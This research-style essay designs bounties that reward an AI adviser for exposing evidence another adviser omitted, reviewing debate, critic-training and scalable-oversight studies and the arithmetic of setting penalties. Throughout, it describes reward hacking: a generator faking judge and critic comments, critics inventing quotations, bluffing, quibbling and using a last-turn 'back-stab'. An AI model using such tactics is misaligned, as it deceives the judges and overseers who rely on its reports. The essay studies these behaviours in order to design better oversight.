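An eight-word quotation can be real and still not answer the claim that A omitted a result. For example, A might have written, "The laboratory carried out a full programme of stress tests in March." That is long enough to pass the automatic check, but it doesn't disclose that the product failed, so deciding whether a quotation answers the claim still takes judgment.

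A search can also miss a disclosure because of how it is worded. If A wrote that "the specimen did not retain its form at four-fifths of nominal", a search for "stress test" would not find it. The overseer could instead ask A to quote the passage in which it disclosed the result. A knows its own submission and has good reason to find the passage, if there is one, because it wants to defeat the claim. The overseer then needs to read only that passage, and can see how hard A had made the result to notice.

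### Establishing what the adviser had

If the designer counts A as possessing every document in the records it could search, a program can answer the third question by checking A's access permissions and the date each document arrived. The date matters because a test report may have reached the records an hour after A made its submission. The logs of permissions and arrival dates need to be outside A's control.

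A claim that fails only this check spares A the charge but needn't cost B its reward.

### Claims that carry their own evidence

The overseer might have to go back through the entire file to answer the last question, whether the omission matters. The designer can prevent this by requiring every claim to come with evidence that the overseer can check within a fixed amount of time or reading.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) uses this rule to grade answers to mathematics problems that may be too hard for people to mark in full. A critic that objects to an answer must supply a "witness", such as a counterexample or the exact line that contains a mistake. A person or model with a fixed budget then checks the objection and rules it upheld, rejected or unresolved. An upheld objection shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer with no upheld objections may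 still contain a mistake that the critics missed.

In the scheme, a critic can object that an answer is too obscure to check, which resembles a claim of omission. The critic has to identify the gap, such as a major step that the answer asserts without justification. If the checker upholds the objection, the answer fails, just as it would for a mistake.

In the experiment, eight models wrote 352 questions and attempted one another's, producing 2,464 answers. A critic that objected to an answer could debate the answer's author for up to five turns each, and the six uninvolved models then voted. A unanimous vote settled the dispute. Otherwise it went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, who spent about 90 hours in total reviewing disputes.

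Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the models. The rankings of the eight models hardly changed, even when the adjudicator was GPT-3.5, which was the weakest at answering the questions. This is encouraging for overseers who know less than their advisers, but it is weaker evidence that a bounty would work, because each bounty depends on a single ruling, while a ranking averages many disputes and mistakes can cancel out.

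For the stress test, B could submit the report's number, the sentence recording the failure, and one sentence on why the failure should change the decision. If the overseer can't settle the claim within its budget, B earns nothing. This rule will leave some true claims unrewarded because they can't be settled within the budget. For example, forty minor complaints might add up to a good reason to reject the product, but no short extract would show that.

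Materiality is also harder to judge exactly than whether a counterexample refutes a theorem. How much the failed stress test matters depends on how customers will load the product, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Marro and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics and warn against using it where objections can't be checked as cleanly. The method can settle the first three questions about an omission better than the fourth.

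### Judges who disregard what they have found

Software can help test whether a disputed document is material by running two copies of an AI overseer, one with the document and one without it. If both make the same decision, the document didn't change the outcome, but it might have changed the decision of an overseer that gave it proper weight.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied how language models judge factual claims when the evidence is mixed. The models could say that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu told them not to pick a side when the evidence conflicted, and gave them three examples of the "conflicting" verdict. On 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, the four main models still picked a side 21.3% to 48.0% of the time.

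One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Some of the evidence refuted the claim for healthy people, and some added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models labeled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

In another version of the test, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list available. The table shows the number of cases in which a model picked a side even though the evidence was labeled conflicting in the dataset.

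| Model | Times it picked a side | Times its own list included evidence for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 |

Even if B exposes the stress test and the overseer records it as a reason to reject the product, the final decision may still not reflect it.

Ruling against some of the evidence isn't always a mistake, though, because an overseer has to approve or reject a product even when the tests disagree. Xu's models could instead say that the evidence conflicted, so the study is only an analogy for this kind of decision. The results also depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu didn't finish an independent human check of them.

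The study suggests asking about an omission separately from the verdict. Xu showed each model the same evidence again in a new conversation and asked only whether it contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The other two models failed a test of whether this question worked on them. A designer could likewise ask one copy of the overseer to rule only on B's claim, not on whether to approve the product. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes rulings on omissions more accurate.

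A majority vote can also hide a useful objection. In 13 of 27 cases where the earlier panel wrongly picked a side, one of its three judges had declined to and was outvoted. When Xu treated the evidence as conflicting if any judge said so, the panel picked a side on 10.0% of the conflicting claims instead of 18.7%, but its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67%. For a panel ruling on omissions, a single dissent might work better as a reason to look again than as a veto.

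### When a critic improves the judge's decision

A correct objection helps only if the judge uses it well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where each answer was known to be right or wrong. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

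The experiment provides direct evidence about how judges handle a critic's objections, but it applies to omissions only by analogy, because the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything when most answers are right. They also reviewed judges' explanations to see how often a judge had checked the answer itself instead of summarising what the debaters said. The checking rates in the table include only correct verdicts, and each range covers a short and a full version of the procedure.

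| Debater and judge | Task | Critic's effect on macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
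| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. The small changes in the other two pairings could be due to chance.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. The study can't show how much each condition matters separately, because there were only five pairings and the unsuccessful ones lacked both conditions.

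The critic helped less when the judge was stronger. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge with the larger 122B model, the critic's benefit on the programming problems fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic and about the same with one.

Telling the judge to be careful didn't always help. The original instructions required it to work through an example and to find a specific input that broke the program before calling an answer wrong. When the judge rejected an answer that both debaters considered right, it had often invented its own counterexample and made an arithmetic mistake. With simpler instructions, the 35B judge improved by 8.2 points without a critic and by 1.4 with one, which cut the critic's benefit to 7.3 points.

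Argument after the critic's opening objection made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the short and full versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An overseer may therefore get most of the benefit by reading and checking the opening objection.

The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mostly erred by approving wrong answers, especially on the puzzles, and seldom caused trouble by inventing objections. But they were free to agree with the proposer and weren't rewarded for objecting. A critic trained to earn bounties may learn to fabricate objections.

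A designer can test for both conditions before offering a bounty. For omissions, B often has a clear advantage over the overseer on the first three questions because it can search the records, but it may be no better at judging how much a failed test matters. An overseer that defers to B on that question could reward it for every trivial document it finds.

### Human and AI judges

If software can't determine whether an omission matters, the designer has to choose who decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared people with weaker AI models as judges of debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The study included 507 human participants, and the researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

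Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing one adviser argue for an assigned answer didn't improve their accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

These figures don't show that people make better judges. Both AI models were right more often before the debate than the people were after it, so the people had much more room to improve. The study is also only an analogy for checking omissions, because the debaters had no private records and nobody asked the judges to rule on an omission.

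How well a judge performs after hearing the advisers matters more to a designer than how much it improves. The best judge may vary with the kind of case, and the only way to find out is to test candidate judges on claimed omissions already known to be real or false.

Groups of human judges did better still when the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. When similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, though the pattern reversed in more varied groups. It therefore seems safer to collect each judge's ruling before they talk to one another.

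### Measuring the hit rate and the false-alarm rate

Two numbers summarise how well the whole checking process works. The hit rate, *s*, is the share of genuine claims it upholds, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of spurious claims it upholds. A perfect process would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. The designer needs both numbers, partly to decide how large the penalty for rejected claims should be.

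Each extra check tends to lower *s*, because a genuine claim has to pass all of them. If each of four checks passes 97% of genuine claims, and their mistakes are independent, *s* is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. The false-alarm rate, *f*, depends more on the weakest check. If the process upholds one in a thousand claims about invented documents but one in five about irrelevant ones, B will soon learn to submit irrelevant documents, and *f* will approach 0.2. The designer should therefore measure *f* separately for invented, already disclosed and irrelevant evidence, and for real omissions whose importance B exaggerates.

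One way to estimate the rates is to plant claims with known answers. Liu and colleagues tested their peer-review checker by taking 25 sentences from a paper and turning each into a complaint that the paper left out that point. A correct checker would refute each complaint when given the original paper and uphold it when given an unrelated one. Theirs gave the right verdict 48 times out of 50.

The combined score leaves the two rates uncertain. If both mistakes were failures to uphold a genuine omission, *s* is 23/25, or 0.92, and *f* is 0. If both were failures to refute a spurious one, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.08. In the second case, with only 25 spurious claims tested, the true *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. To be 95% confident that *f* is below 1%, a designer would need about 300 spurious claims with no false alarms.

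The planted complaints were also easy to judge. Real disputes will include results that A disclosed in unusual words, and B will choose the claims it expects to be accepted. The designer should therefore also have someone with full access to the records check a random sample of rulings on claims that B actually made.

Suppose the overseer has upheld 300 claims and rejected 700, and the auditor examines 100 of each.

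| Overseer's ruling | Total claims | Genuine claims in the audit of 100 | Estimated genuine | Estimated spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 300 | 90 | 270 | 30 |
| Rejected | 700 | 5 | 35 | 665 |

There are about 305 genuine claims, of which the overseer upheld 270, so *s* is about 0.89. It upheld 30 of about 695 spurious claims, so *f* is about 0.04. The 10% from the first row is the share of upheld claims that were spurious, not *f*.

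The audit of rejected claims needs to be large. If 5 claims in a sample of 100 turn out to be genuine, the true share could be roughly 2% to 11%. Across 700 rejected claims, that is about 15 to 78 genuine ones, so *s* could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.95.

The share of upheld claims that are genuine depends on what B submits as well as on the overseer's accuracy, so most upheld claims can be spurious even when the error rates are low. Suppose the overseer upholds genuine claims at a rate of *s* = 0.9 and spurious ones at a rate of *f* = 0.05. If half of B's claims are genuine, about 95% of the upheld ones are too. If only one in twenty is genuine, then out of 1,000 claims the overseer upholds 45 genuine ones and about 48 spurious ones, so more than half of the bounties go to spurious claims.

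## What critics learn when they are paid for objections

The number of spurious claims Adviser B submits depends on how it was trained. The untrained critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* seldom invented objections, but they were not rewarded for objecting. Other researchers have trained critics whose reward rises when a judge disbelieves their opponent. Those critics learned to exaggerate and quibble, and some learned to lie. Their objections concerned mathematics rather than missing documents, so this evidence applies to omission bounties only by analogy.

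### Training a critic against a judge

The main experiment comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned two roles. The generator wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the critic read the solution and either objected or agreed. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was right. Training did not change the judge.

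The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator earned the share of votes that went to it and the critic earned the rest, so if the generator got six of the eight votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Both reasoned privately before writing anything the judge could see. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, because they wanted to imitate tasks where nobody has the answers.

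A generator trained without a critic, for comparison, learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It wrote fake remarks from the judge and from a nonexistent critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge accepted one wrong solution to a counting problem that included the words "Bob can't find flaws", Bob being the critic's name in the prompts.

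Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a real critic and 72.6% without one. A generator rewarded directly for right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and the researchers admit that they overstated its statistical certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The critic was more useful for stability, since accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts kept matching the right answers. Developers without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so without a critic they would probably train for too long and end up with a worse model.

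### How the critic learned to object

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward favors objecting even when the generator's answer is right. If the critic agrees with a right answer, all eight votes may go to the generator, and the critic earns 0. If it raises a bad objection that sways one vote, it earns 1/8. An objection that sways nobody also earns 0, so the critic loses nothing by objecting.

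Instructions didn't prevent this. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. An alternative prompt told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest it was correct. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way.

Some of their objections were good, pointing to steps that the generator had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a few votes, and the critic's reward counted every vote. Rewarding the critic only when it won a majority would remove the reward for most quibbles. However, the researchers averaged the votes to give training a smoother signal, and a majority rule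 would make that signal less smooth.

Two sample critiques show the difference. In one problem, the generator had to find the minimum of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic replied, in under 100 words, that at this bound a cubic equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge checked the point and rejected the answer. In the other problem, the generator correctly solved an equation involving logarithms. The critic wrongly claimed it had mishandled the case where the first term was zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

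In both critiques, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error". The phrase comes from the critic's instructions, where it was meant to rule out trivial objections. The critic had learned to use it for bluffs as readily as for real mistakes.

### What the word limits changed

These critics had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critics wrote much longer messages and won on almost all prompts, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Google DeepMind's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the generator's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The researchers think debate training will normally teach critics to exploit the judge unless the designer restrains them.

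They limited the part of the critic's output that the judge could see to 50, 100 or 150 words, and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. The critic could still reason privately at length. All three limits stopped the critic from taking over, and peak accuracy was similar at each. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy held up. The post describes critics using bold type and capital letters, and demanding that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

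A short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers suspect that their limit blocked some substantive objections, but they didn't measure how many. For objections about omissions, the limit's effect would depend on the evidence left out. Adviser B could easily describe one failed stress test in 150 words, but it might struggle to explain why two mildly bad results from tests of different things together justify rejecting a product.

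### A judge that is easier to fool

In a separate experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic came to rely mainly on bluffs. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Even its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge had the full solution and could have checked the quotations against it, but the critic still swayed it easily.

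With the weaker judge, letting the generator reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the generator's accuracy close to what it achieved with the stronger judge and no reply. But the generator also began using bold type and capitals in its replies and accusing the critic of bad behaviour. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, adding a reply brought no improvement.

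The researchers also told some players to mislead the judge. A generator told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction, apparently because it could win more easily by solving the problem. A critic told to argue for the wrong verdict kept inventing arithmetic mistakes, and the weakened judge kept believing them. Together with the failure of the "Honest Broker" prompt, this suggests that models follow an instruction only as long as they are rewarded for doing so.

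The critic's bluffs don't seem to come from an inability to recognise correct solutions. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. This is a reason to base rewards on whether a claim is true wherever the designer can check, as software often can when the claim is that a document exists.

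### When a dishonest critic is acceptable

The DeepMind researchers accept that the critic may lie, provided the generator learns to give correct answers. In their scheme, the critic exists only to improve the generator's training. After training, they keep the generator's first answer and discard everything else. In the post, they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

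This argument would apply to a designer who used B only to train A to disclose its evidence. Even then, false accusations could do harm by teaching A to disclose everything, as the threat of losing a patent taught some applicants to do. The argument doesn't apply when the overseer uses B's claims to make an actual decision. The overseer may reject a safe product if B persuades it that A hid a corrosion test that nobody ran.

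### Why a similar experiment had a worse result

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment in which the judge got worse. In its longer version, a model proposed a solution, a copy of the model criticised it, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word. After about 50 training steps, a weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

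The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy.

Even so, the proposer's solutions became more accurate. Training can improve the proposer as long as correct solutions get more reward on average than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. The proposer still does better by being right, but an overseer that acted on the judge's verdicts would reject four out of five correct solutions. An improvement in the proposer's work therefore doesn't show that the critic's objections are reliable.

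| | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Model's accuracy at the start | Just below 67% | Close to the maximum, according to the DeepMind researchers |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words |
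| Who spoke last | Critic, in the main experiment | Critic |
| Effect on the judge | Verdicts stayed about as accurate | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. They say the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve and judge most of its problems, and they think this led the team to handicap it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Easy problems would give a critic more reason to bluff. A critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most one case in ten if the generator is right nine times out of ten, but up to one in three if the generator is right two times out of three.

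The length of the critiques seems at least as important. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques nearly four times as long as DeepMind's highest limit, and DeepMind's critics dominated when they had no limit. The two teams may therefore have seen much the same behaviour, which DeepMind then restricted. No experiment has varied length and difficulty separately across the two designs, so this remains a guess.

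Wells and colleagues blame the game for giving the critic no incentive to be honest and for letting it speak last. DeepMind's main experiment also had both features, so they can explain why critics bluff but not why the judge did well in one study and failed in the other. Wells and colleagues suggest that both sides could make their final statements simultaneously, which would rule out the back-stab, or that the game could penalize the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. They hadn't tested either change. Their plotted results come from one run of each version, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the single-adviser comparison.

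### Catching more faults and inventing more

Critics can invent faults even when their reward counts false claims against them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code. Human contractors rated whole critiques, with instructions to favour those that were accurate, thorough, concise and free of nitpicking. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT trained to earn high predicted ratings. Its reward didn't depend on defeating an opponent.

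Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and recorded what they had done, so they could tell whether a critique had caught the bug. When the researchers used unaltered code instead, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics performed worse. The same approach could work for omissions. The designer would leave a known document out of A's submission and check whether B reports it.

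CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. But longer critiques, which tended to catch more, were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues therefore built a search that let them choose how thorough a critique should be. It generated 28 samples for each piece of code and selected the critique with the highest value of

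predicted rating + (*m* × number of passages criticised),

where *m* is a bonus for each passage that the critique comments on.

For example, suppose a critique of three passages has a predicted rating of 2.0, and a critique of six passages has a predicted rating of 1.4 because some of its comments look doubtful. If *m* is 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, and the search picks the shorter critique. If *m* is 0.3, the totals are 2.9 and 3.2, and it picks the longer one. Raising *m* finds more real bugs but also more false ones.

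An omission bounty would have a similar effect, because each extra claim also raises the expected reward. CriticGPT's search added *m* for each extra comment, correct or not, whereas a bounty is awarded only if the overseer upholds the claim. With a bounty of *b* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, an extra spurious claim earns *fb* on average. If *b* is 6 and *f* is 0.05, B gains an average of 0.3 from each one, which is enough to encourage more of them if B loses nothing by making them.

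A person checking the critic's work can improve the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

### Checking objections or freezing the critic

DeepMind's critic earned reward for any doubt it created, whatever the reason. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training models on open-ended writing tasks, the critic instead names a specific requirement that it predicts the text will fail, and a separate validator checks whether the text meets it. RLAC trains both the writer and the critic on the result. This is closer to a bounty than to a verdict reward, because the critic gains nothing from emotive language unless it also misleads the validator. The method still depends on a validator that can reliably check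 the kind of requirement the critic names.

The designer could also leave the critic untrained, so that it never learns to bluff. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the one the judge preferred. On programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, improving only the proposer worked about as well as improving both sides. If that holds more generally, rewarding the critic's objections adds risk for little benefit.

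However, DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the generator. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Selecting among existing outputs finds only behaviour that the model already shows fairly often, whereas full training can develop new tricks, so the generator may learn to get past a critic that never changes. A frozen critic is reasonable to try first because it needs no further training, but the designer should watch for the generator learning what the critic misses.

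### Which habits should carry over to omissions

All of these critics could find what they needed in the solution or code they were reading, but B would have to search A's records. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an exposure reward would make B search more thoroughly, and more about how B would present what it found or failed to find.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, studied a setting closer to the problem of hidden evidence. They trained a small model to debate questions about short stories against a copy of itself. The judge could read only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in the answer that debater defended. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser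 to persuade the judge produced no such gain. This is direct evidence that rewarding advisers based on the judge's verdict can help when they control what the judge sees.

Debate kept most of its advantage over a single adviser, though, when the debaters wrote their speeches without seeing each other's and the judge read them together. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the other side's evidence and less from the attacks. In a sample debate about why a family was travelling, each debater accused the other of misinterpreting a quotation and said the story never mentioned the motive the other had proposed. Such claims take few words to make, and a judge who can't read the story can't check them.

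The refusal to concede should carry over from mathematics to omissions because the reward causes it. If B earns nothing by agreeing that A's submission is complete, it will learn to say that something is missing. It can nearly always find something, since no submission includes every document in a large file.

If B were rewarded for exposing omissions, it would exaggerate their relevance, much as a critic in mathematics nitpicks. The problem would probably be worse than in mathematics, because it is harder to settle how much an omission matters than whether a quibble changes an answer. B would also learn to call every omission decisive, as DeepMind's critic did with the errors it reported, so the overseer should ignore that label and look at the evidence.

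Padding and emphatic language should carry over too, because they exploit the judge and depend little on the subject. DeepMind found some support for this when it trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The ability to convince the judge transferred to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next. But all the problems were mathematical, so it is uncertain how far such tricks would transfer to a product safety decision.

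Whether B invents evidence probably depends on how that evidence is checked. The weakened judge failed to catch false quotations from a text it could read, so the designer shouldn't rely on the overseer to catch them. A program that matches each quotation against the records would make most invented documents useless to B. B would then have more reason to make false claims that the program can't check. For example, B could claim that A never disclosed a result that A had described in different words, which would be equivalent to falsely accusing the generator of misreading the problem.

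DeepMind's stronger judge could resist a bluff by working through the mathematics itself. An overseer that can't see A's records has no similar way to test B's claims about them, so it is closer to the weakened judge on any question it can't check. It would also be vulnerable to the back-stab. B could agree throughout the debate that A's submission looked complete, then allege an omission in its last turn, when A could no longer point to the page where it had disclosed the result. Letting A reply briefly to every claim of omission would prevent this.

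## Penalising false claims without silencing true ones

DeepMind's critics kept objecting partly because failed objections carried no penalty. Penalising Adviser B for each claim of omission that the overseer rejects would discourage false claims. But the overseer also rejects some genuine claims, so honest advisers will sometimes be penalised too. If the penalty is large enough, B will do better to keep quiet about the failed stress test.

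### The range of workable penalties

No published scheme seems to set its penalties by the following method, so the figures are illustrative arithmetic and not experimental results.

Let *P* be the penalty. With a bounty of *b*, a hit rate of *s* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, B earns on average

*sb* − (1 − *s*)*P* from a genuine claim, and

*fb* − (1 − *f*)*P* from a spurious one.

The designer wants the first amount to be positive and the second to be negative, which happens when

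*bf*/(1 − *f*) < *P* < *bs*/(1 − *s*).

With a bounty of 6, a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the penalty has to be between 1.5 and 24. At a penalty of 5, B gains 3.8 on average from a true claim and loses 2.8 on average from a false one.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24 |
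| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, the overseer is as likely to uphold a false claim as a true one, so no penalty can deter false claims without also deterring true ones. A larger bounty doesn't help, because it raises the minimum penalty that deters false claims and the maximum that doesn't deter true ones by the same proportion. Only better checking increases the ratio of the maximum to the minimum.

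B often stands to gain more than the bounty. If winning the verdict is worth 20, and B will lose unless the overseer upholds its claim, then an upheld claim is worth 26, including the bounty of 6. The penalty must then exceed 26 × 0.2/0.8 = 6.5 to deter a spurious claim, so a penalty of 5 is too small.

The upper limit for such claims also rises, to 104. But B may know of a genuine omission that the overseer wants on record although it won't affect the verdict. Reporting it still earns only 6, so its upper limit is still 24, and a single penalty for both kinds of claim has to be between 6.5 and 24. With the poor checker in the third row, a single penalty would have to be above 26 and below 9, which is impossible. The designer could instead set a larger penalty for claims that B says should change the verdict. This would also give B a reason to stop calling every omission decisive.

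The upper limit on the penalty is lower still if B has to search for the evidence. Suppose each search reduces B's payoff by 1 and has a 25% chance of finding a genuine omission. Reporting a find must then bring B more than 4 on average, which at a hit rate of 0.8 lowers the limit from 24 to 4. With a penalty of 10, B would still benefit from reporting an omission it already knew about, but not from searching for one.

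### When the adviser isn't sure

B will often be unsure whether its claim is genuine. It may have the stress test but suspect that A described the result somewhere in different words. If B thinks the claim is genuine with probability *c*, the overseer will uphold it with probability

*u* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*,

and the claim is worth making when *u* is greater than *P*/(*b* + *P*). The penalty therefore determines how sure B has to be before it speaks. The table uses a bounty of 6, a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2.

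| Penalty | Chance of success that B needs | How sure B must be that the claim is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | More than 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 67% | 78% |
| 24 | 80% | Certainty isn't enough |

The designer can work out which claims are worth hearing. Suppose it costs the overseer 1 to check a claim. Exposing the stress test is worth 6, as before, and wrongly upholding a spurious claim costs 6, because the overseer rejects a product that was worth approving. A claim is then worth checking if

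6 × 0.8*c* − 6 × 0.2(1 − *c*) > 1,

or when *c* is above about 0.37. A penalty of about 4.3 leads B to make these claims and no others. That is near the bottom of the range from 1.5 to 24, so a designer who picks a penalty in the middle would lose many useful claims.

Even a well-chosen penalty may silence an adviser during training. If only a fifth of B's early claims are genuine, B loses about 1 per claim on average at a penalty of 4.3. It may learn to stop making claims before it has learned to search well. Starting with a low penalty and raising it as B improves might avoid this.

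### Genuine claims that are hard to prove

B chooses its claims based on what the overseer will believe, which isn't always what is true. Suppose the overseer upholds half of B's claims about irrelevant documents, but only 30% of genuine claims that rest on many small complaints. Deterring the claims about irrelevant documents takes a penalty above 6, but any penalty above about 2.6 also deters the genuine claims. Averaging *s* and *f* across all claims would hide this problem.

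It can help to distinguish between claims that the overseer finds false and those it can't settle. Suppose it reaches the following rulings.

| Claim | Upheld | Unresolved | Found false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Spurious | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Penalising B for every claim the overseer doesn't uphold gives a workable range of 1.5 to 9. Penalising B only for claims the overseer finds false gives a range of 3 to 36, so the upper limit is twelve times the lower one instead of six times. This benefit depends on the overseer leaving genuine claims unresolved more often than it finds them false, as it does here. The benefit would disappear if B learned to write spurious claims that nobody could settle.

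### Forfeiting a stake

One way to collect a penalty is to make B put down a stake, something of value that it forfeits if the overseer rejects its claim. This is the same as a penalty in expected value, but B must already have the stake, so it can't incur penalties greater than what it has.

Machine-learning conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can handle, so Zhong (2026), in *Position*, proposes that authors stake points on each paper they submit. They would deposit perhaps 10 points, earned by reviewing other people's work, and get them back if the conference accepted the paper or if it was at least a fair attempt. This is a useful analogy for claims of omission because authors lose no points when an honest attempt fails.

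Zhong supports the idea with experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two teams independently reviewed the same papers. The teams agreed most often on clear rejections and much less on borderline papers. A forfeit limited to the worst submissions would therefore depend on the judgments reviewers make most reliably. But the experiments didn't test the deposit itself, and Zhong describes the point values as hypothetical.

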